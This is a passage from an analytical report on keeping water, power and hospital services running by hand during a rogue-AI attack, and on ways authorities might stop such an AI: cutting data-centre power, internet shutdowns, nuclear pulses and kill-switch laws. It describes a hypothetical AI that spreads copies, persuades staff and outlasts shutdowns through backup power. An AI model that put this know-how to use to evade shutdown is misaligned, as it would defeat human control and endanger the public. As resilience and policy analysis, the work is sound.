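Druzin and colleagues don't discuss manual fallbacks, but their reasoning suggests that no end date can be planned for them. They argue that humanity may get only one chance to keep control of a superintelligence, whereas slower dangers such as climate change leave some room for trial and error. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that when harm could be serious and irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventive action. They consider this a general principle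 of international law and argue that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI now.

Lawyers disagree about what the precautionary principle requires, and critics say that, taken strictly, it would forbid both regulation and inaction, since either could do harm. Opponents of AI safety laws also complain that the laws require companies to plan for imaginary disasters. Druzin and colleagues answer that by the time there is proof, it could be too late to act.

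Even if they are right about prevention, fallbacks may still be worth having. The bleak conclusion concerns an AI that could beat any fallback, but many less capable systems could still damage a water supply, and holding out against those for a few more weeks might matter a great deal. Prevention could also fail, or work in one country and not in another. The precautionary principle seems to apply to fallbacks as well. If uncertainty is no excuse for delaying regulation, it is hard to see why it should excuse a town that has never practised running its water plant by hand.

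Others reply that people could harden infrastructure even against a very capable AI. Gruetzemacher, building on work by the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater, argues that defenders needn't outsmart a superintelligence if their systems rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. A power station, for example, might have a shutdown control that works only by hand and require two people on site to authorise a restart. An AI would then have to use less certain methods, such as persuading staff. If it had a 30 per cent chance of persuading each person and needed to persuade four, its chance of success would be under 1 per cent.

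That calculation has the same flaw as the one about finding copies. It assumes that the four people decide independently, but a convincing forged order from their manager might fool all of them at once. Human attackers have already beaten some of these protections. The Stuxnet malware damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection. Hardening could also take years, and would leave gaps wherever a country or company didn't bother. An AI might find an attack that nobody had thought to guard against.

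Although these are good reasons not to rely on hardening alone, they do little to weaken the case for attempting it. Hardening also helps protect infrastructure from criminals, hostile states and people who misuse an AI that obeys them perfectly. Gruetzemacher adds that this work is politically easier than slowing down AI development, which seems right for small measures such as manual shutdown controls. He concedes that it is unclear which organisation could manage the whole effort. Manual fallbacks are among the less speculative parts of this work, because Braham and Plymouth both needed theirs in July 2026, in an attack that nobody has blamed on a rogue AI.

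## How long essential services can run by hand

Utilities, factories and hospitals have worked without their computers for anything from a morning to most of a year. In the best-known cases, the manual fallback lasted until people repaired the computers. These cases show that a fallback can last at least that long, but only under the conditions of the time. A nationwide attack would probably be harder to endure, because everyone in these cases could still rely on places the attack had not affected.

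### The Ukrainian grid in December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers disconnected 30 substations of Kyivoblenergo, a regional Ukrainian power distributor. The outage there lasted three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by a security training institute and the North American power industry's threat-sharing centre. The attackers hit two other distributors within the same half-hour. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which drew on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations.

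The attackers used the distributors' own control software to open breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. They then tried to slow the repairs by wiping computers, corrupting the built-in software of devices that carried commands to the substations, and scheduling the servers' backup power to switch off. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US programme on industrial cybersecurity, traces the preparations back to May 2014, 19 months before the blackout.

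Field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, as SANS reported at the time. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway attribute the speed largely to operators who still knew how to run the grid manually. The operators had done so after earlier lightning strikes and equipment failures.

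The emergency ended for customers that evening, but two months later CISA found all three distributors still running under "constrained operations". Lee and Conway, who both investigated the attack, say the companies went without their automation for almost a year. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, so he has some interest in stressing lasting damage. Still, the figure is plausible, because SANS and E-ISAC describe the corrupted substation devices as unrecoverable, and new ones would have taken time to buy and install.

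If manual fallbacks must hold until trusted normal service returns, then in Ukraine they had to hold for closer to a year than to six hours. The case is encouraging because three companies supplied their customers for months with badly reduced automation, and nobody has reported that they had to ration power as a result.

However, they did so in favourable conditions. SANS and E-ISAC rate the attack's effect on the national power system as low because it reached only a very small share of Ukraine's consumers. It hit local distribution but left the power stations and long-distance lines running, so a worker who closed a breaker reconnected a town to a live grid. In a national blackout, closing the breaker would only connect the town to a dead line, and the town would have to wait for a black start.

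The distributors also had at least some telephone service. Lee and Conway say that the attackers cut some of the operators' communications, but the public network must have been working, because the attackers needed it to flood the call centre. American investigators travelled to Ukraine to help, and a joint working group began in January 2016. The country's other distributors were free to lend crews and equipment, which they could not have done if the same attack had hit them all.

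An AI might also give the crews less time. Lee and Conway estimate that the 2015 attack took about 20 people and 45 minutes of manual work. A year later the same attackers had software that could do the job in 45 seconds at any substation with the right equipment. Closing a breaker by hand achieves little if someone can open it again remotely a moment later, so crews would have to cut the remote control first. After the 2015 attack, CISA advised operators to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process", as it might be if a rogue AI controlled it.

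### An aluminium producer and a health service

In March 2019, ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) spread through Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. The company refused to pay and switched many plants to manual operation. Its smelters kept up normal production with more work by hand. A week after the attack, the company said that most of the division that presses aluminium into shaped parts was running at 70 to 80 per cent of normal output, but that the division's building systems unit was almost at a standstill. Norsk Hydro also had to postpone its first-quarter results from April to June.

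The most likely reason for the difference is that a smelter makes much the same metal every day, while a maker of building parts depends on computer records of who ordered what. A water works is more like the smelter, because its staff have to keep flow, pressure and dosing within known limits, and yesterday's settings will usually work today.

Norsk Hydro had electricity throughout. A smelter that loses power for more than a few hours can be ruined because the metal solidifies in its pots, and workers could not have prevented that by hand. The company could also hire outside security specialists, and its employees could use their mobile phones. An attack on the grid and the telephone networks would have removed most of what its manual fallback depended on.

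Ireland's public health service, the HSE, shut down all its computer systems on 14 May 2021 after a ransomware attack. Hospitals switched to pen and paper. Emergency care continued, but hospitals cancelled many outpatient appointments, and staff struggled to access scans and earlier test results. A review that the HSE commissioned from the consultancy PwC found that by 21 September, a little over four months after the attack, technicians had decrypted every server and restored 1,075 of 1,087 applications. Many of the important systems had come back sooner.

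Unusually, the attackers gave the HSE the decryption key after six days without being paid, and PwC thought recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without it. The Irish military and private contractors helped with the recovery. The hospitals' lights, water and heating stayed on.

A hospital can usually postpone a scan for a week with little harm. Over four months, some of the patients waiting will have undiagnosed tumours. A level of service that is acceptable at first may therefore become unacceptable, even if the hospital can still maintain it.

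### What gives out first

If the grid goes down along with the computers, stored energy and stored water run out before anything else. Backup batteries last from minutes to hours because they are mainly meant to supply power until a generator starts. A town's water tower keeps the taps running for a while. The Ten States Standards, a set of design rules that many US water utilities follow, call for storage equal to about one day's average use, which lasts two days if residents halve their use.

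Generators are the next limit. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has long asked them to plan for 96 hours without outside support, but it has not required them to keep 96 hours of fuel on site. Water utilities vary even more. Some have fuel for several days, and some small ones have no generator. Once stored fuel runs out, generators depend on deliveries, which other utilities would want at the same time.

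Staff wear out more gradually. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A department of two, like Braham's, could do it only if each worked 84 hours a week, which few people could keep up for more than a couple of weeks. But a small town may not need anyone at the plant at night. If the pump can fill the tower in eight hours, two people taking turns could run the plant every day on 28 hours a week each, and might keep that up for months.

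A bigger system is harder to run this way because its sites are spread out. Suppose a city has 14 sewage lift stations, as many as Plymouth lost, and someone must check each one every four hours. If a visit takes half an hour including the drive, a full round takes seven hours, so the city needs two people on the road at all times. That comes to more than eight full-time workers just for the sewage pumps. They would probably come from maintenance jobs, so less repair work would get done.

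Water treatment chemicals last for weeks. The Ten States Standards recommend storage for at least a 30-day supply, but that storage is rarely full. A plant that reorders when ten days' supply is left will have 10 to 30 days' worth when an attack begins, and an AI that could read the plant's records might attack when stock is lowest. Using less water makes the supply last longer, because the amount of chemicals needed is roughly proportional to the volume treated. Stockpiling a year's worth is hard because liquid bleach, a common disinfectant, weakens in storage.

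Spare parts run out unpredictably. A plant might go six months without a serious breakdown or lose its only well pump on the second day. An attacker can also use up the spares deliberately, as the attackers in Ukraine in effect did when they ruined the same kind of device at many substations. SANS and E-ISAC advise utilities to work out how many spare devices they would need and to arrange to borrow from one another. Borrowing works well only when the other utilities aren't in trouble too.

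| What | Level of service | How long | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup batteries | Vital computers and communications | Minutes to hours | Typical purpose of such batteries |
| Water already in a town's tower | Normal use, no pumping | About a day | US design standard |
| Generator fuel at a hospital | Essential equipment | About four days | US planning benchmark; actual stocks vary |
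| Two people covering one post day and night | Constant supervision | Perhaps two weeks | Rough estimate from working hours |
| Treatment chemicals at a water works | Normal treatment | Up to 30 days from a full store | US design standard |
| Norsk Hydro's worst-hit division, 2019 | 70–80% of output, except in one unit | Reached after a week | Company figures |
| Ireland's health service, 2021 | Emergency care, reduced routine care | Just over four months until nearly all systems were back | PwC's review |
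| Ukrainian distributors, 2015–16 | Normal supply with reduced automation | Almost a year | Lee and Conway |

The figures for fuel, water and chemicals assume that no deliveries arrive, while the companies and hospitals in the last three rows kept receiving them. This probably explains most of the gap between a few days and a year. A service with power and regular supplies can run by hand for months, but without them it can run only until roughly when its first essential stock runs out.

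Which limit a service reaches first depends on the kind of attack. If a rogue AI disabled the controls of a town's waterworks but left the grid alone, fuel would hardly matter, and the first problem would be tired staff. If it blacked out the region, the same town might be in trouble within a day or two, however skilled its operators were.

### A target of weeks to months

On 5 May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, which asks American operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to work in isolation. It follows the 2025 Australian advice that the three-month target comes from. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA wants operators to be able to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months". CISA also wants them to assume that telecommunications, the internet, vendors and suppliers are unreliable, and that intruders already have some access to their operational technology.

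CISA asks operators to first identify their most important customers, such as hospitals or a military base, and set a target for what those customers must receive, such as a number of megawatts or gallons a day. Operators then work out which equipment they need to meet the target and how to run it with everything else disconnected. They should also practise replacing systems that an attack has disabled. Matthew Rogers, an expert on industrial control systems at CISA, described the aim as a "minimum viable set of operations" in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*.

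Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, pointed out that an energy utility can choose which customers to supply when capacity is short, but water systems are not built to do that. A town can ask everyone to use less water, as Braham did, but it can't easily send its last clean water only to the hospital.

In July 2026 CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and other partners added detailed advice on isolation, much of it about connections that people forget. A pump controller may have its own network and still depend on an office server to check passwords, look up addresses or set its clock. If staff cut the link to that server, the controller may stop working hours later for no obvious reason. The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one part alone can miss shared dependencies. They also recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan.

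Isolation also gets riskier with time. Isolated computers miss security updates, and staff have to carry data in and out on memory sticks, which can also carry malicious software. The machines that scan those sticks may be out of date too. These problems matter little over a week, but over several months they could give an intruder a way back in.

The agencies concede that complete physical isolation may not be feasible for operators that have widely scattered sites or deliver their core service over the internet. They advise these operators to encrypt the connections they must keep and to be able to rebuild their systems quickly. Such operators would have to rely more on these measures against a rogue AI, because the connection would still exist.

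Critics mostly accept the goal but doubt that operators will reach it. In CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026), Richard Forno of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, said the plan would require a great deal of standby equipment, which many companies would not pay for. James Winebrenner, head of the network security company Elisity, said that operators can't plan to work without third parties until they can list them, and that most can't. A contributor to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* thinks most utilities are less isolated than they assume. Winebrenner and the POWER contributor work for security companies, which would gain from more spending on the problem.

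Forno's objection applies mainly to utilities that want to unplug without their customers noticing, and less to those that would provide only a minimum service. A town that is willing to ration water and send people to turn valves doesn't need a duplicate of every system, though it still has to pay for people, fuel and chemicals. Hidden dependencies seem a more serious difficulty, because a utility could pay for everything it thinks it needs and still fail because it missed something. A utility can find these dependencies fairly cheaply by disconnecting for a day and seeing what breaks.

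Small utilities may not be able to run by hand without outside help. Lee and Conway say that thousands of American gas, water and electric utilities share contractors for basic computer support, and that many can't spend money on cybersecurity without a state regulator's approval. They think free government assessments don't give these utilities what they need, which is money to hire people and buy equipment.

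The government's capacity to help is also limited. By the time of the launch, CISA had begun trial assessments of operators' ability to work in isolation, and its regional offices were to do much of the work despite heavy staff losses. The administration had by then approved 329 hires across the agency. But Geller (2026) reported on 1 September, in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, that regional staff would stop offering six other kinds of assessment because of concerns about workload. The isolation assessments were still going on three weeks later.

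Nobody has yet published evidence that operators can meet the target of weeks to months. Rogers said that short tests of separate parts can look fine, and that operators won't know whether a plan works until they have tried it on the whole system. Based on the table, a full trial might fail if, for example, a water works ran out of chemicals. A full store could last for weeks without deliveries, but to last three months the works would need two more full loads or would have to cut its output to a third.

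CISA was also planning for hostile states rather than a rogue AI. It says that CI Fortify should prepare operators for a "geopolitical conflict", according to TechTarget's *CISA launches critical infrastructure cyber resilience initiative*, and American officials worry particularly about Chinese sabotage during a war over Taiwan. CISA adds that the preparations would help whatever the cause of a disruption. That seems right for the equipment and training, since operators need the same ones to run a pump by hand whoever disabled its controller. It is less clearly right for how long operators should prepare to work by hand, since a war can end in a ceasefire and an attack by an AI might not.

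### Could people run everything by hand for good?

Towns had running water and electric light long before utilities used computers. People who think a rogue AI could never be eradicated might hope to return permanently to the methods used then.

Water and power systems were partly automatic even before computers. In a water works, a float could switch off the pump when the tower was full. In a power station, a mechanical governor opened the steam or water valve when the turbine slowed. Electromechanical relays, which work with magnets and moving parts, tripped breakers in a fraction of a second when a line failed, faster than a person could. People read the gauges, kept records and dealt with anything unusual. At important substations they worked in shifts and took instructions from a dispatcher by telephone.

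All of this counts as a manual fallback here, because none of the equipment is on a network. Some of it is easy to bring back. Float switches, for example, are cheap, still sold, and already a common backup in sewage stations. A small water works with a well, a tower and simple disinfection could probably run this way indefinitely, as long as it had power and chemicals. It would spend more on wages, and staff would notice faults later than they do now.

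A national grid would be much harder to return to manual operation. Utilities have replaced many electromechanical relays with digital ones and withdrawn the staff from most substations. A company with 200 substations now run from a small control room would need 840 workers, or 4.2 per post, to keep one person at each substation around the clock. Recruiting and training that many people after an attack would take many months. Dispatchers would also need to reach them by telephone, and modern telephone networks themselves depend on computers.

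Some newer equipment cannot be run by hand. Solar panels produce direct current, and an electronic inverter turns it into the alternating current the grid uses by switching it thousands of times a second, which is too fast for a person to do. Without inverters, a grid would lose its solar power, its batteries and most of its modern wind power, and would have to rely on older kinds of power plant. Hospitals could keep notes on paper indefinitely, but they could not use a CT scanner without its computer.

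A country could still disconnect its equipment from computer networks permanently, since an inverter or a pump controller can work on its own. If it kept its local controllers and gave up remote control, it would need more staff and would run its grid less efficiently, but it could keep solar power and CT scans. This seems much more realistic than running everything by hand permanently, though it depends on whether the country can trust the controllers.

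### Whether anyone still knows how

Utilities have kept a lot of manual equipment but may have lost more of the knowledge needed to use it. After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, SANS praised the Ukrainian operators and warned that utilities which rely more heavily on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. The Ukrainian distributors were automated too, and SANS and E-ISAC think this helped make them attractive targets, since it let attackers open breakers remotely. But their staff had stayed in practice because equipment failed often enough to require manual work.

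This is only one case, and the people who interpreted it were explaining a success after the fact. Better evidence comes from aviation, where pilots have worked with heavy automation for decades. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

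The sample of 16 pilots is small, and running a water works differs from flying an airliner. But if the finding carries over, most operators could still start a pump or turn a valve. They might be worse at noticing that a gauge was wrong, or at working out how closing one valve would change the pressure across town. An attacker who had tampered with the gauges would be relying on this weakness. Hour-long manual drills in which every instrument reads correctly would do little to correct it.

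Lost skills are most dangerous in the first hours, when an inexperienced crew may flood a basement or damage a pump while a hospital's generator uses up its fuel. Crews that get through the first week will have had more practice than in the previous ten years, and they can teach others. So a fallback that starts badly may improve for a month or two, until the chemicals run low or something breaks that nobody can replace.

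## Whether cutting power or networks would stop the AI

Manual fallbacks last much longer with electricity and deliveries than without them, so how a government tries to stop a rogue AI affects how long a town's fallbacks last. Disconnecting one building hardly affects the public, but blacking out a region or shutting down the internet could exhaust the town's fallbacks faster than the AI's own attack would.

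### One data centre or a whole region

Big data centres usually take power from the high-voltage grid through their own substations, so a power company can disconnect one without blacking out nearby houses. But most operators install backup power to keep the computers running when the grid supply fails.

If grid power is cut, batteries immediately power a data centre until its diesel generators start. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires enough fuel on site for 12 hours, and many operators keep enough for one to three days. Some AI sites also have gas-fired power plants, often because they couldn't get a large enough grid connection in time. The durations below are typical of the industry, but sites vary.

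| Power source | When it takes over | How long it lasts | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Immediately | About 5 to 15 minutes | Switch them off on site, or wait |
| Diesel generators | Within about a minute | 12 hours to three days without deliveries | Shut them down on site, or stop the deliveries |
| On-site gas plant | Already running, or soon after the cut | As long as the pipeline delivers | Shut it down on site, or close the gas supply |

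*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, calls a grid cut "at best a weak backstop" and cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid. In July 2024, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia switched to their own power almost simultaneously after a fault on a transmission line. This caused more difficulty for the grid operators than for the data centres, because about 1,500 megawatts of demand suddenly disappeared. A government disconnecting many sites would have to stagger the cuts, or it might destabilise the grid that the towns depend on.

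To stop the computers straight away, someone has to cut the backup supply as well, which usually means going to the site. Most data centres have emergency shut-off controls designed for fires and electrical accidents. With cooperative staff, using them might take minutes. The controls usually can't shut down only one customer's AI, though, and somebody has to make sure nothing restarts automatically.

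Waiting for the diesel to run out is more realistic at the largest sites. At typical rates of fuel consumption, generators supplying 1,000 megawatts would burn about 270,000 litres an hour, or more than 200 tanker loads a day, which hardly any operator could arrange during an emergency. Microsoft said in 2025 that it had left out generators and battery systems for the AI chips at its Fairwater site in Atlanta because the local grid was so reliable. If those chips still have no backup, opening a breaker would stop them at once. Among large sites, those with their own gas plants are probably the hardest to stop from outside.

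A regional blackout would work much less well, because the public has less backup power than the data centres. If the authorities blacked out a region at 8:00 on a Monday morning, a data centre's generators would be carrying its load by 8:02. Many mobile phone masts would go dead during the day as their batteries ran down, and towns without generators would have emptied their water towers by Tuesday morning. A data centre with two days of diesel would run until Wednesday morning. One with a gas plant might still be running the following week, while a hospital that planned for 96 hours would run out of fuel on Friday.

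The gas might fail sooner, since some pipeline equipment runs on electricity. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts at gas facilities reduced the supply of gas to power stations. But a blackout that cut off gas to the data centre's gas plant would also cut off gas to power stations the region needs to recover, so the public would be without electricity for longer.

Blacking out a region might make sense if the authorities knew roughly where the AI was running but not in which buildings. That seems unlikely if the AI needs large data centres, because investigators who could trace it to northern Virginia could probably trace it to a few companies' buildings there. It is more likely if the AI is spread over small machines, but then it would probably have copies in other regions too.

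### Who can order a disconnection

Power companies disconnect customers for unpaid bills and during fires, but a utility would want much clearer legal authority before cutting off one of the country's largest customers on suspicion of hosting a rogue AI. In Texas, which has many of the biggest AI sites, the closest thing to that authority is the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), a law on very large electricity users.

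Legislators wrote the law to keep the Texas grid reliable as data centres connect to it. Its connection rules apply to customers who request a new or larger connection that would take one site above 75 megawatts, or above a lower threshold if regulators set one. These customers must tell their utility about backup generators that can meet at least half of their demand. In an energy emergency, once the grid operator ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it can have the utility order such a customer to cut its use or run its generators. A data centre can therefore comply by starting its generators, which keep the AI running.

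A stricter rule applies during firm load shed, when ERCOT has to cut off customers to prevent the grid from collapsing. Utilities must then be able to cut the supply to large customers, and must arrange the equipment for this before connecting them. The law firm Butler Snow, in *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, reads the rule as covering all non-critical customers on the high-voltage grid who connected after 31 December 2025. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, whose first buildings were already running in 2025, may therefore be at least partly exempt.

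The law also sets up a voluntary scheme in which large customers offer to use less power in an emergency. The trade publication Utility Dive describes it as a counterpart to the mandatory cuts. ERCOT must give these customers at least 24 hours' notice, which is reasonable for a heatwave but very slow for stopping an AI.

All of these powers depend on a shortage of electricity, so the law doesn't let anyone disconnect a data centre because of what its computers are doing. It could still help, because the equipment for cutting off new sites would already be in place and a later law would only have to add a reason to use it. Also, if an AI attacked the Texas grid and caused a shortage, ERCOT could cut off data centres without having to show that an AI was responsible, though the data centres could then run on their own generators.

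Colgan and colleagues conclude that other American law doesn't fill the gap, because neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI's power fast enough. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. If the company running the system refused to act, the realistic option would be a court order. They list five ways such an order could fail, including trouble locating the AI, backup power and uncertainty about who has authority. They add that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision.

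The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, illustrates their complaint. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to restrict or shut down a model after, for example, unintended behaviour that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The developer would have to carry out the order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers. This could work well while the AI runs on machines the developer controls, but it would do little about a stolen copy on someone else's machines. In October 2026 the bill was still some way from becoming law, and ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reported that the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a related bill.

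British ministers have no such power either. The Labour MP Alex Sobel told the House of Commons that there is "no big red button" for a dangerous data centre (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). *Alex Sobel's amendment* to a cybersecurity bill would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or an AI system in one, during an emergency. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The European Union's AI Act requires ways to deactivate AI systems safely, but Druzin and colleagues note that it doesn't address the risk of an AI escaping control.

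The missing laws would matter most if a building's owner denied that the machines inside were involved, or if switching them off would also cut off thousands of innocent customers. The legal dispute could last longer than a town could manage on manual fallbacks.

### How many sites there are to disconnect

The largest AI data centres are few enough to list. *Data centers*, a database that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and other evidence, covers 99 sites worldwide. Together, their computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 with cooling and other overheads. New York City's demand peaks at about 11 gigawatts. Most of the large sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas.

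The biggest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 megawatts, and Stargate Abilene has 824. The five largest account for about 28 per cent of the power of all 99 sites.

A government's own list would need constant updating. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from 6 November, still listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Epoch expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so Colossus 2 might have anything from about 890 to 1,740 megawatts. Governments could get better numbers by asking the power companies.

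Disconnecting 99 sites would be a big operation. A country could plan for its share of it, but other AI compute would remain connected. In *AI data centers*, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it tracked in September 2026 held 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Much of the other 56 per cent was probably in smaller data centres, which Epoch finds harder to detect.

A rogue AI might not need much of that remainder. The 10-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needed at least 16 servers to run one copy. If each server draws about 10 kilowatts, an unlisted 50-megawatt site could run about 300 copies. Whether 300 copies could sustain an attack on a whole country is uncertain, but they could certainly cause trouble for some towns. Disconnecting the known sites would work best if the authorities did it before the AI moved.

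### What shutting down the internet would involve

If the authorities couldn't find the computers running the AI, they might try to cut off the computers' connections instead. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines whether the United States could do this worldwide, at short notice and without other countries' agreement. It assumes an extreme case, in which the AI threatens a catastrophe and has spread around the world or soon will. It also assumes that the AI could keep running without human maintainers, which the previous sections gave some reason to doubt. Its conclusions therefore apply to an AI much harder to stop than one in a few known buildings.

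Vermeer first considers disrupting the routes that data take. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, which exchange information about the addresses they can reach. If the biggest international carriers all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would have to control almost all of these carriers, most of which are probably based abroad, and nobody publishes a definitive list of them. Monitoring systems might also restore the routes automatically, and an AI could perhaps set up new ones through smaller networks.

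The domain name system translates names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers use. Switching off its 13 root servers would have little immediate effect, although they look like an easier target because only 12 organisations run them. Nine of these have headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Nearly 2,000 duplicate servers around the world would also have to stop, and other computers keep copies of recent answers. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail only after about a day.

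Even then, a computer that already has the numerical address can still connect, and an AI could store the addresses it needed. A water manager trying to order chlorine from a supplier's website would have more difficulty, since few people know any numerical addresses. Like a regional blackout, this cut might therefore affect the public more than the AI.

Disconnecting the physical links would be more thorough. Networks pass traffic to one another in buildings called internet exchange points. There are more than 1,000, but a small number carry a disproportionate share of the traffic. Vermeer thinks that disabling the top 10 to 20, along with key groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. According to one estimate he cites, 50 to 70 per cent of internet traffic passed through data centres in one Virginia county in 2016, though traffic may have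 moved since.

But he doesn't think anyone could physically disconnect the whole internet in time to matter. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites in many countries. Large companies also have private cables that bypass the exchange points, and satellites would still connect places that had lost their cables. The internet would probably slow down a lot but keep running.

Slowing the internet by disconnecting the main exchange points might slow the AI's spread considerably but still leave it able to attack any utility it could reach. Copying 10 terabytes of model weights takes a little over two hours at 10 gigabits a second, but more than nine days at 100 megabits. The delay could give investigators time to find the AI's existing copies before it made more. However, an instruction to stop a pump is tiny and would get through almost as quickly as before.

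Vermeer concludes that all of these measures would at best contain the AI. People would still have to eradicate it, and to coordinate that work without the internet. Investigators in different countries couldn't easily compare findings or send one another software for detecting copies. Shutting down the internet might therefore reduce the number of copies to find but increase the time it takes to find each one, and both affect how long manual fallbacks must hold.

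Vermeer considers searching with a "hunter/killer" AI, which would spread from machine to machine and delete the rogue AI wherever it found it. Its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only stolen machines. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than his other options, but nobody has built one for this purpose, and people might lose control of it too. It would also need a network to spread through, so a government that cut the networks in the first hour could make the later search harder. In his example of a combined plan, people release the hunter/killer AI first and shut down the internet afterwards.

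Authorities could instead disconnect the cables of one suspicious data centre, which would isolate the AI inside it and leave the rest of the internet working. A water works can also isolate its own controls without waiting for anyone to find the AI. Neither cut protects the rest of the world, but both are much easier to carry out and reverse than a global shutdown. Vermeer's study excluded local network cuts, so his doubts about a global shutdown don't apply to them.

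### Nuclear explosions to disable electronics

The most drastic method in Vermeer's study is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The resulting electromagnetic pulse creates sudden high voltages in wires, which can destroy connected electronics. Barnett and colleagues also mention pulse weapons as a subject for research, in case an AI spreads to so many personal computers that nobody can switch them all off.

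Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. A pulse can reach more than a million square kilometres, but it is close to full strength over only about 100,000, and the contiguous United States covers about 8 million. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. The detonations would also have to be spaced out so the atmosphere could recover between them, and nobody knows how long that would take.

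Nobody knows how much this would damage the AI. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have designs that protect their equipment. Long wires pick up much more of the pulse than short ones, so power lines are especially vulnerable. A government might therefore wreck its own grid and leave many of the chips working.

Vermeer says the pulse would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight back. Other nuclear powers would also have to believe that the United States was attacking an AI and not them, though the explosions would look exactly like a first strike. He considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, and thinks the method may not be viable. It would be about the worst choice for manual fallbacks, since every town under the pulse could lose its grid, telephones and perhaps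 spare controllers at once.

Where authorities can identify the target, Vermeer suggests cutting power to a cluster of data centres or to a region instead. He thinks measures of this kind are probably critical to an overall strategy, but he didn't examine local power cuts in detail because he was looking only for methods with worldwide reach. His paper therefore isn't evidence that switching off a data centre can't work.

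### What a cut would cost the towns

Vermeer expects that shutting down the internet without preparation would cause massive economic harm and significantly harm people's well-being. Industrial controls, finance, traffic control and public safety all use it. Many telephone calls now travel over the same kinds of networks, so repair crews might have to rely on radios.

Once the authorities cut the networks, even a town that the AI never attacked would start using up the time it can hold out without them. If its pumps run on local controllers, its water service might hardly change at first. But staff would have to visit sites they normally monitor remotely, and they couldn't order or pay for supplies in the usual way. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If even one in ten needed outside help within a month, that would be about 5,000 systems, compared with the 30 or so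 towns that the Minnesota attackers hit in July 2026.

The cut could delay repairs in towns that the AI had already attacked. In the earlier example, a town had to hold for 54 days. If the authorities kept the internet down for 30 days after the cut, and repairs couldn't start without vendors who work online, the town would have to hold for 84 days. A town that could hold for 90 days would have six to spare instead of 36, and a full store of treatment chemicals would run out weeks before the 84 days were over unless deliveries continued.

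A utility could avoid much of this delay by keeping on site the software and instructions it needs to rebuild its controllers without the internet. The isolation guides from CISA and its partners already recommend something similar. Vermeer argues that governments should also plan together before a crisis, so that they could take quick local and national measures instead of attempting a single global cut.

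Disconnecting one data centre spares the public most of these harms, but essential services may use the same site. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that suddenly shutting down a model could disrupt work overnight at businesses that have built AI into their operations. Security companies benefit from such worries, but this one seems fair. The disruption would matter most to a utility that relied on the same model for its emergency planning.

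This suggests that the authorities should start with the smallest cut that might work, such as cutting off the buildings where they believe the AI is running. If they are wrong about where it is, towns lose little by waiting while the authorities try something else. Cutting a region's power or the whole internet could also fail to stop the AI, and would leave towns less able to hold out during further attempts. However, an AI that notices a small first cut might spread before the next one. A government would have to judge whether a narrow cut was more likely to let the AI escape than a wide one was to exhaust its towns.

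### Chips that stop without a licence

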